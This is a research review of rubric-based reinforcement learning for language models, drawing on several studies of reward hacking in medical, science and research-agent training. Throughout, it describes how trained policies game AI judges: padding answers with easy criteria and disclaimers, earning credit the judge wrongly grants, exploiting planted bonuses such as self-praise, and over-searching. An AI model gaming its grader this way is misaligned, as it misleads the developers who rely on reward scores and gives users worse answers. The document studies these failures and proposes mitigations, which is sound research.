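Even a fixed rubric can reward the wrong work at scores below its maximum. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) notes that, under a weighted sum, different patterns of met and missed criteria can earn the same reward. The earlier rubric for the market report gives 5 points for a sound estimate, 3 for consumer segments, 2 for links and 2 for not presenting the forecast as certain. Suppose two reports both earn the points for not presenting the forecast as certain. If the first has the estimate but no segments or links, it scores (5 + 2) / 12, or 0.58. If the second has segments and links but no estimate, it scores (3 + 2 + 2) / 12, also 0.58. Only the first is useful to a client who needs the estimate.

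*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that this makes easy criteria the natural target. In a medical answer, correctly deciding whether the patient needs urgent care may earn as much as a reminder to stay hydrated. The decision requires clinical reasoning that the model can't always manage, while the reminder is trivial to add. Unless the policy can meet every criterion, it will raise its reward faster by adding reminders than by improving its decisions.

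A reward can limit this trade in several ways. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed serious error cancels the credit for everything else. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) accounts for dependencies between criteria, so a response earns no credit for a later step when an earlier one is missing. Another option is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it.

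Under joint grouping, the value of each criterion depends on the others in its group. Suppose the 20 equally weighted items form four groups of five, each worth 0.25. If the items are independent, raising one item's chance of passing from 0.7 to 0.91 adds 0.25 × 0.21 × the chance that the other four all pass. If each of those four has a 0.3 chance of passing, the gain is only 0.0004. If each has a 0.95 chance, the gain is 0.043, about four times the gain under the weighted sum. Grouping therefore discourages adding isolated easy points, but it can strengthen the incentive to repeat the last uncertain point in a group that is almost complete.

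### Longer answers that were less appropriate

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests these ideas in medicine. It trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-8B, on medical rubrics for 300 steps and repeated each version with three random seeds. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then gave the answers two scores. "Coverage" is the score on detailed criteria written for each case in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care.

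With the usual weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. To the message "My baby has a fever", one trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One was that a referral to emergency care should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking help.

The effect appeared with two judges from different model families. Comparing the answers without seeing any rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it decided and the other in 94%. Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal and attributed it to gaps in the rubrics, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how the criteria combine and keeps their wording the same.

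The incentive was already present before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the training reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When points were given only if all the criteria in a group were met, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

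The researchers then trained models on several versions of the reward. Their method, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as one description. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing an emergency, possible causes, expected tests, and clear communication. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition that makes the answer fail the group whatever else it contains.

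| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the token limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

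Halving the token limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only 1.1 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 points, almost a third of the loss, with answers only 11% shorter. In this experiment, the extra length was a result of the problem, not its cause. The weighted sum rewarded easy additions, which made the answers long, and a tighter limit did not change which sentences were worth including.

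Other remedies support this explanation. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, along with smaller changes to other weights, left appropriateness at 25.3. Ordinary training on example answers from the same collection of rubrics raised it to 66.3, so the medical material did not cause the low scores. A strong penalty for departing from the untrained model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4 because the model had learned little. Adding one criterion for addressing the question, staying in scope and suiting the person asking raised appropriateness under the weighted sum to 34.2, but answers were still about 10,600 characters long. That criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, so this gain is less surprising than the others.

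A judge that read the whole unchanged rubric and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group. The results therefore don't show that a strict "all must hold" rule is the best replacement for a sum. None of the three rewards scores each small criterion separately and adds up the results.

The effect also depends on the task. On a separate test with the same four general criteria for every subject, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Grouping the original criteria helped much less in science than in medicine. On a benchmark of scholarly questions that rewards broad coverage, the weighted sum scored higher than ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1. A market report could resemble either case. A client who wants one defensible estimate has a need like the patient's,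 while a client who wants a survey of the whole market may value the breadth that the weighted sum encourages.

ProRubric still left appropriateness 17.3 points below the untrained model's. One reason is that it adds together the scores for separate groups of criteria, so an answer can compensate for failing one group by passing others, and extra material can still raise the score. The researchers also tried putting all the criteria into a single group, which prevents this compensation and comes closest to a task that is simply done or not done. Appropriateness was about the same, at 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5, and roughly two thirds of the groups of attempts received identical rewards, so the policy could learn nothing from them.

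## What do models do when the grader keeps paying?

Training on a rubric can make answers longer without making them better, either because the judge gives credit for points that aren't in the answers or because the rubric has no penalty for extra text. To distinguish these causes, Mahmoud and colleagues trained models against a weak judge and a strong one, then had a panel of better judges grade the results with and without the rubric.

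### Credit for things that aren't there

The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. It trained on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, each with a rubric that the policy never saw. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. The panel, which was not used in training, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares each training judge's verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the panel's majority vote.

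| Training judge | Subject | Same verdict as the panel | Credit the panel refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% |

To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues identified, every 25 training steps, the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%.

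With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medicine with the weak judge, their rates rose nearly as they had for the 7-billion-parameter policy, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

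The rise in the rate is better evidence of learned exploitation than the rate's level is. A judge that errs at random will sometimes credit a criterion it refused 25 steps earlier, even if the answer has barely changed, and the measure counts these errors as new credit. The steady rate under the strong judge may be mostly this kind of error. The measure also misses some exploitation, because it leaves out any wrong credit that even one panel member accepts.

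The weak judge's errors hurt the policy's performance on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The weak judge's scores kept rising until the end or very near it, so a developer watching only the training reward would have had no reason to stop training.

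Language models sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied, and in 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the right one. For example, a judge might credit a market report with an analysis of consumer segments when the report only mentioned pensioners' incomes. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the split between the three causes was almost the same.

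Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the decline without a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, collected its answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to end training, although it wouldn't help an agent decide when to end a report.

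### Text the rubric never charged for

A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to those from the original model on 500 questions. The panel's three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

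| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points while conciseness fell by 2.91. The judges without a rubric were still instructed to score conciseness, among other qualities, and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. That probably enlarged the gap in overall scores. It explains less of the fall in factual correctness, and each of the three AI judges separately preferred the original on at least 68% of the questions. However, no physician compared these answers.

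A stronger training judge limited the harm. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even the science model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it was trained from.

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what a judge has to check. Criteria met by including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those met by avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented rule, carried 8.6%. The rest fitted neither description. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could become bloated, misleading or irrelevant.

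Yang and colleagues give an example from the same collection of rubrics. The question is what age range is typical for children with nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. A one-sentence answer would serve a parent well, but it would fail most of the rubric's 16 criteria. Some require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two medical names for the injury, each used at least twice. Only two criteria require the answer to be brief or keep to the subject.

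During the medical run, the share of "must contain" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "must avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, require no medical knowledge and improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Criteria that required a specific factual statement, which made up half the total weight, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

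Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over the same run. When different checkpoints answered the same question, the answers that met more "must contain" criteria tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.53. For "must avoid" criteria, the correlation was −0.005. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model on rubrics with a different balance of the two, so they can't show that the balance caused the growth.

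They repeated the analysis with questions and rubrics from HealthBench, where "must avoid" criteria have 22.5% of the weight. Answers grew by a factor of only 1.7, and overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. But they tested the same model, which had been trained with the original rubrics. The comparison therefore shows that the damage varies with the questions, but not whether training on a more balanced rubric would have prevented it.

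The policy had no access to the rubric, which may also have encouraged longer answers. The untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions by the panel's strict count when its instructions included the criteria, and 0.25 when they didn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the criteria above 0.38. So the model could already meet most of the criteria if it was given them, and a policy without them can improve its chances by covering more topics. An agent writing the market report would be in the same position if it weren't told whether the rubric covered housing, travel or medicines.

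Extra material adds errors even when the error rate stays the same. Checkpoints that met more "must contain" criteria also made more false claims (correlation 0.20) because they made more claims overall, while the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (correlation −0.01).

### A score that peaks and falls

Researchers saw a similar pattern with learned reward models before rubrics became common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023, as Yang and colleagues recount, that when a policy trains against a reward model, true quality rises at first and then falls while the reward keeps rising. Yang and colleagues looked for the same curve in rubric training and tested whether ignoring criteria at random would flatten it.

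Researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions from separate benchmarks. In medicine, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and fell 21.5 points by step 600.

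Rubric Dropout, with 30% or 50% of the criteria ignored at each step, barely changed the peaks but slowed the decline after them.

| Stronger judge's score, 8-billion-parameter model | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Peak without dropout | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| Average over steps 400–600, no dropout | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Average over steps 400–600, 30% dropout | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| Average over steps 400–600, 50% dropout | 30.1% | 57.4% |

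Dropping half the criteria recovered about 2 of the 3 points lost in medicine and 7 of the 17 lost in science. Even with 50% dropout, the science score at step 600 was still 16.4 points below its peak.

Yang and colleagues explain the gain mathematically, though they call this intuition, not an established mechanism. Let *c* be one criterion's contribution to an attempt's lead over its group. If training ignores each criterion with probability *f*, the expected lead is (1 − *f*) times the sum of the *c*'s, and its variance is *f*(1 − *f*) times the sum of their squares. Suppose two attempts both lead by 10 points and *f* is 0.5. The first attempt's lead comes from one criterion worth 10 points, and the second's comes from ten criteria worth 1 point each. Both now lead by 5 on average, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and only about 1.6 for the second. Random dropping therefore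 makes the training signal noisier for answers that rely on a single trick, such as opening with a tidy list to satisfy "well-organized", than for answers that are better in many ways.

The method works less well when several criteria repeat one requirement. If three criteria all reward the same list, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes the reward completely only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. The dropout rate can also be too high. At 60% dropout, the medical score was half a point lower than with no dropout.

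The science result is more convincing because both dropout rates helped at all three model sizes. The gains in medicine are small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% with no dropout.

### Biases planted on purpose

Both of these studies use stronger AI judges as a proxy for true quality, but those judges may share some of the weaker judge's preferences. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid part of this problem by building a known flaw into the reward. They added 0.5 to the normal rubric score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature that was useless to the reader: certain words, a particular format, a blessing,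 or self-praise. Because they recorded the normal score separately, they could see when a policy started earning the bonus instead of giving better answers.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset. In those six, the total reward kept rising while the normal score stalled or fell. The model that learned to praise its own medical answers scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

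In the two remaining combinations, Wang and colleagues think the feature was too rare in the model's answers for training to find it. Where exploitation occurred, it began between steps 68 and 478, and sooner when answers with the feature were already more likely to be good. Length wasn't one of the planted features, but if the pattern extends to it, a policy should start exploiting length early, because longer answers often do meet more criteria.

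### Do judges like length for its own sake?

Researchers suspected that graders favour length before rubric training began. By 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had found that people rated longer summaries more highly. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues and Saito and colleagues reported that AI judges preferred long answers, and Saito's group found that this preference differed from the human one. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues showed that the preferred response in training comparisons was disproportionately often the longer one, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which reviews part of this history, warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove useful content, and that correcting one bias can shift the pressure onto others.

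Recent measurements still find a link between length and score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures length bias in current reward models by rank correlation and reports values of 0.27 to 0.37. In one case, an attempted correction raised the figure from 0.37 to 0.44. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares AI judges' verdicts on different answers to the same medical question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and scored 0.59 more on the rubric.

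The bias varies greatly between judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in many languages, finds that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less. Yang and colleagues trained against GPT-4o-mini, and Mahmoud and colleagues used it as their weak judge, so some of the growth in those runs may come from its particular bias.

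One of the largest recent length effects comes from very short texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 *Guardian* science articles and four AI judges pick the better summary in each pair. The longer one won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that is a lead of about one point. When the models had to keep each summary close to a tenth of its article's length, the average difference shrank to about one word and the longer summary won 57%.

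The length of a report can be almost unrelated to its graded quality. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) graded 800 reports, 16 for each of 50 expert-level tasks. The correlation between word count and report quality was −0.02, and the rank correlation was 0.10. Within individual tasks, the correlation was between −0.2 and 0.2 for 36 of the 50, so the overall result was not simply due to tasks that favoured long reports cancelling out tasks that favoured short ones.

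The two results are compatible, partly because the judges had different jobs. The summary judges chose between two texts that were often near-paraphrases, so a small advantage could decide the choice. The *DEER* judge rated each report from 1 to 10 on a fixed list of points, with an expert's notes on what the report should cover, so it never had to break a tie. *PRIMEAPE* provides direct evidence that close calls bring out the bias. When people called two responses equal and an AI judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time.

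The *DEER* correlation also leaves out the part of the score most likely to reward volume. It covers five qualities of the writing and analysis, but the full score includes two more for the use of outside information, which partly depend on counts. By the published formula, these counts stop adding to the score at 136 valid claims, 91 supporting citations and 37 supporting references, so this part of the grader has a stopping point, but it is a high limit.

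A third difference is what the extra words contain. Fourteen more words may add a fact to a short summary, while another page of a long report may only repeat one. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, found that longer reports met more criteria, and attributes this mainly to their wider coverage rather than a bias toward long text. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from 24 exam questions. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.7, but models whose answers were 2.3 times as long scored no better overall. Judges that have an official answer to check against seem to give credit for the required points and ignore the rest. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) describes an AI judge that followed the rubric's content more closely than human raters,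 who tended to mistake length for quality.

Coverage can be superficial. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The resulting report ran to about 12,000 tokens but contained only a few sentences about the orientation problem. An AI judge scored it 9.26, while human experts gave it 5.87.

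These correlations don't show what a policy would gain by writing more. In *DEER*, the long and short reports on a task came from different systems. If a strong system writes briefly, its high scores can mask a benefit that each system would get from writing more. *RubricAtlas* (2026) compares ten research agents and does find that longer reports score higher under both of its judges, but it doesn't treat length as the cause.

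*DRBench Pro* (2026) comes closer by having the same models repeat the same 24 tasks with a target of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank from an average of 2,252 words to 1,198, and their score for knowledge coverage fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. Cutting almost half the words lowered the score by less than an eighth. A reader might prefer the shorter reports, but training a model on this score alone would favor the longer ones.

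### How much is overproduction?

No experiment directly measures how much of the extra length depends on a weak judge, but the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues allow a rough estimate. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one. In science, they grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one removed about 40% of the added text in medicine and nearly 60% in science. This suggests that around half the extra length depended on a judge that was easy to fool or biased toward long answers, while the rest remained even under a judge whose verdicts matched the panel's 92% of the time.

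With the weak judge, at least 65% of the credit the policy had newly gained by the end in medicine, and 75% in science, came from exploiting the judge's mistakes. With the strong judge, at least one panel member accepted roughly three quarters or more of the new credit. The credited material was mostly present in the answers, and some of it was useful, as the lasting gain on HealthBench shows. The rest was overproduction. This padding also exploits the grader, but the policy could earn the reward without deceiving anyone. Developers of leading models can use better judges than GPT-4o-mini, so overproduction is probably most of the grader exploitation they face, unless their policies find errors that these small models could not.

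These experiments can't show whether the same pressure would lead a policy to acquire resources. In the training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, the policy received a question and wrote one answer. It had no search tool to call, account to borrow or second agent to start, so all it could use more of was text. Late in Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, every sampled answer reached the length limit.

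## Do research agents search more because graders reward comprehensiveness?

Research agents appear to search too much mainly because the reward doesn't penalize extra searches. Rewarding broad coverage may contribute, but agents search too much even when the right answer is a single name or date, and DR Tulu-8B, which learned to write long reports from rubric scores, settled at three or four tool calls per report.

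### What the reward pays for

A report-writing agent works in a loop. It plans what it needs to know, calls a tool, reads the result and decides whether to call another. The agent in *DR Tulu* has three tools: a web search that returns short extracts, a browser that returns the text of a page, and a search of scientific papers that returns paragraphs. The loop ends when the agent writes its answer, as it has no separate action for stopping. It can't search again if it notices a gap while writing, so if it has any doubt about its evidence, it has a reason to do another search before writing.

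*DEEPRUBRIC* trains a similar agent, also with 8 billion parameters, on this reward:

0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search.

Each part runs from 0 to 1.

| Part | What raises it | When more tool calls stop raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Meeting the criteria for the question | When they no longer help to meet a criterion |
| Format | Correct layout, citations and at least one tool call | After the first call |
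| Citations | The share of claims that sources support, plus a small bonus for distinct sources | When they no longer add support; the bonus ends at six sources |
| Search | Making tool calls | After the sixth call |

The search part is the number of valid tool calls divided by six, up to 1. Each of the first six calls adds about 0.017 to the reward, and further calls add nothing. Opening a page counts as much as running a search. What the calls find doesn't affect this part of the reward, so six nearly identical searches would earn the full 0.1. The developers chose the limit to avoid rewarding excessive searching, although the agent may take up to 20 tool turns in training.

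Two other parts of the score also reward searching directly, but only slightly: the first tool call adds 0.02 through the format score, and the bonus for distinct sources adds at most 0.016. The rest of the citation score is an average over claims, so adding another supported claim to a fully supported report doesn't raise it.

Searching earns indirect reward mainly by improving coverage. A *DEEPRUBRIC* rubric has seven criteria on average. If they have equal weights, a search that lets the report fully meet a criterion it had missed adds 0.5 / 7, or 0.071, more than four times the direct reward for a call. A seventh search with a one-in-twenty chance of doing this adds an expected reward of only about 0.004, but the reward function deducts nothing for the extra call.

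How much breadth this encourages depends on what the rubric tests. *DEEPRUBRIC* starts with a tree of sub-questions that has about 39 end points, selects about five, and writes both the question and the rubric from them. An agent that answers the question therefore covers what the rubric tests, and it earns nothing for material on the rest. A second model checks that the question and rubric match, and mismatches were the most common reason for its revisions. An agent has more reason to search widely when the rubric tests points the question doesn't suggest, just as hidden criteria may have encouraged longer answers in the medical experiments.

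Other developers cap the direct reward for searching at fewer calls. *DR Tulu* and *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) both give a search bonus for up to three calls. The research-agent setup in *Decomposed Subtasks* also includes a penalty for reports longer than about 6,000 characters, but it is off by default. In all three systems, an agent that keeps searching after the first few calls can raise its reward only by improving the report.

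### Better reports without more searches

DR Tulu-8B provides the most detailed record of how such a reward affects searching. Its developers first trained it to imitate about 16,000 example runs, then trained it on rubric scores for 4,000 steps. During the second stage, the average number of tool calls fell, slowly rose, and fell again after thousands of steps. The length of the agent's output, including the search results it read, followed the same pattern. The agent averaged three or four calls, close to the averages of 3.5 and 3.1 in the two largest sets of example runs.

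Over the same period, the reports' average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 after imitation to 65.6 after rubric training. On one benchmark, the score for comprehensiveness rose from 36.3 to 44.2. The agent therefore learned to write more comprehensive reports without a lasting increase in searching, even though its rubrics kept changing to favour whatever distinguished the better reports.

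One reason may be that further searches added little. The developers tested the agent with limits of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 tool calls. Scores generally stopped improving at about five, although the rubric-trained agent sometimes did better with a limit of ten. A grader can reward coverage without encouraging many searches if the first few find most of what earns credit.

The token limit may also have discouraged searching. *DR Tulu* suggests that searching declined late in training because the agent was learning to stay within its tool-call limit and its output limit of 16,384 tokens. If search results count towards the output limit, every search leaves less room for the report. *DEEPRUBRIC* allows 28,288 tokens per response and up to 4,096 per tool result. If tool results count towards that response limit too, six results of maximum length would leave only about 3,700 tokens for reasoning and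 writing. An agent with a much larger limit might search more under the same grader.

The tool call counts are also noisy because the project ran out of search credits several times, and the agent retried the failed calls, which temporarily raised the count. Those episodes don't explain why the average stayed low, but they make small changes hard to interpret.

A second training run shows that the starting model matters too. When the developers skipped the imitation stage and started directly from Qwen3-8B, the agent made significantly more tool calls and earned a higher training reward, but scored much lower on the outside benchmarks. Both runs used the same grader, so the grader can't explain the difference between them. The comparison also doesn't show that the extra searches led to the higher reward, because the two agents wrote different reports.

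### Agents trained on short answers search more

*DR Tulu* compares several open agents on questions about scientific literature, and the results suggest that agents trained to give short answers search more than agents trained to write reports. We would expect the opposite if rewards for comprehensiveness were the main cause of heavy searching.

| Agent | Main training task | Tool calls per question | Rubric score |
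|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | Long reports | 4.3 | 92.4 |
| WebExplorer-8B | Short answers | 9.1 | 78.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | Short answers | 23.0 | 89.5 |

Tongyi DeepResearch made more than five times as many tool calls as DR Tulu-8B. Its answers were about 13% longer but covered slightly less of the rubric. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the agents differ in size, tools and training data, and DR Tulu-8B could make at most ten calls. Still, an agent can learn to search 23 times without a grader that rewards long reports.

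*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes a 32-billion-parameter agent from the Chinese company StepFun, argues that optimizing for short questions with hard-to-find answers produces agents that behave like web crawlers, collecting scattered facts without combining them into an argument. StepFun instead trained its agent to plan, check and write as well as search, and scored the agent's reports with a checklist.

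The example runs that an agent imitates can also teach it to keep going. To produce some of its examples, StepFun had an expert model answer a difficult question, asked it to reflect if the answer was wrong, and let it try again up to three times. If the model eventually succeeded, StepFun kept the whole run but deleted phrases that revealed the hint, so that the model seemed to have noticed the mistake by itself. Imitating such runs can teach an agent useful self-correction, but because the agent doesn't see the signal that prompted the second attempt, it may also learn to recheck answers that were already right.

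The training examples for DR Tulu-8B suggest that how much an agent searches depends more on how hard the information is to find than on the length of the answer. GPT-5 averaged 3.1 to 3.5 tool calls on requests for long answers and 2.3 to 3.7 on most sets of short-answer questions. It averaged 8.6 on short-answer questions written to resemble BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks for facts chosen to be hard to find.

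### Searching after the answer is found

The best evidence on excess searching comes from *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained small Qwen models to answer factual questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Agents could search up to five times per question, and the reward depended only on how well the final answer matched the correct one. These tasks are bounded, and a longer or more thorough answer has no advantage.

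The agents still learned to search too much. By step 50, almost every attempt included a search. Tang and colleagues also found that the share of searches agents made after finding sufficient evidence rose throughout training and approached 50%.

In tests on seven sets of questions, all three models trained this way also searched on every question they could have answered correctly from memory. Tang and colleagues report that only 13% to 16% of searches in these tests were redundant, but here they count a search as redundant if the model's own answer to the search query agrees with the documents returned. They defined redundancy differently in training, so the lower figure doesn't contradict the 50% seen there.

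Group-relative training can make agents search more than they need to. On a hard question, attempts with more searches are more likely to be right, so training makes searching more likely. On an easy question, every attempt may be right, whether it used one search or five. The attempts then get the same reward, so training doesn't discourage the extra searches.

An agent can therefore over-search even if its grader doesn't reward comprehensiveness, as long as searches sometimes help and are never penalized. The same could happen to an agent writing the market report under a strict pass mark, which doesn't penalize extra searches either.

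### Charging only for the excess

Tang and colleagues tried to reduce searching by adding a fixed penalty for each search. The number of searches fell sharply, but the agents skipped some they needed. Accuracy was lower than with no penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each search subtracts 0.05. An unskilled agent has a 5% chance of answering correctly from memory and a 15% chance after three searches. Searching three times adds 0.10 to its expected reward but brings a penalty of 0.15. The agent therefore does better by guessing, and if it always guesses, it never learns to search well enough to outweigh the penalty.

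A fixed rule also becomes outdated as the agent's knowledge changes during training, because a search that was necessary early on may be unnecessary later. In one run, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

Tang and colleagues' method, SAAS, estimates how much searching each question currently requires. The agent attempts the question eight times, four times with search and four times without. The penalty depends on the results:

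- If at least two of the attempts without search are right, every search costs 0.05.
- If none of those attempts is right but at least one attempt with search is, the method finds the successful attempt that used the fewest searches. Each search beyond that number costs 0.05.
- In all other cases, searching is free.

If the successful attempts at a question used two, three and five searches, they earn 1, 0.95 and 0.85 respectively. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, but a completely wrong answer earns 0, so an agent can't gain by giving one to avoid the penalty. Tang and colleagues also begin training without the penalty and introduce it only when accuracy stops improving.

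Searching fell by 43% to 67%, while average accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with SAAS | Searches without penalty | Searches with SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 |

The timing of the penalty matters. When Tang and colleagues applied it to the smallest model from the start, accuracy was 40.9%, with 0.95 searches per question. When they estimated the need for searching once, before training, and never updated the estimate, accuracy was 42.8%. Both versions searched slightly less than the full method but were several points less accurate, so searching less doesn't by itself explain why SAAS works.

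The results also differed by kind of question, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, which mostly asks for single facts, the largest model went from 2.26 searches to 0.56, and its accuracy barely changed, from 73.9% to 74.0%. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several pages, it went from 3.02 searches to 0.96, and its accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6%. Nearly all the searches removed on TriviaQA were unnecessary, but some of those removed on HotpotQA were useful.

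The way SAAS sets its allowance may contribute to that loss. The allowance is the fewest searches that worked in any one attempt, which may be too few to work reliably. If an agent searches once and guesses the rest correctly, SAAS treats one search as sufficient and penalizes other attempts for checking.

### How much is due to comprehensiveness?

The grader in Tang and colleagues' experiments didn't reward comprehensiveness, so such rewards caused none of the excess searching. Most of it probably happened because searches carried no penalty, since adding one removed around half of them with little loss of accuracy. Some of the rest came from the agent's uncertainty. Someone who knows the correct answer can tell when the agent has enough evidence, but the agent can't be sure, and the lower accuracy on HotpotQA under the penalty suggests that some extra searches were sensible checks.

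These two causes reinforce each other, so neither accounts for a fixed percentage of the extra searching. Even an agent that is 99% sure of its answer has a reason to keep searching if another search carries no penalty, and a small penalty would stop it without making it more certain.

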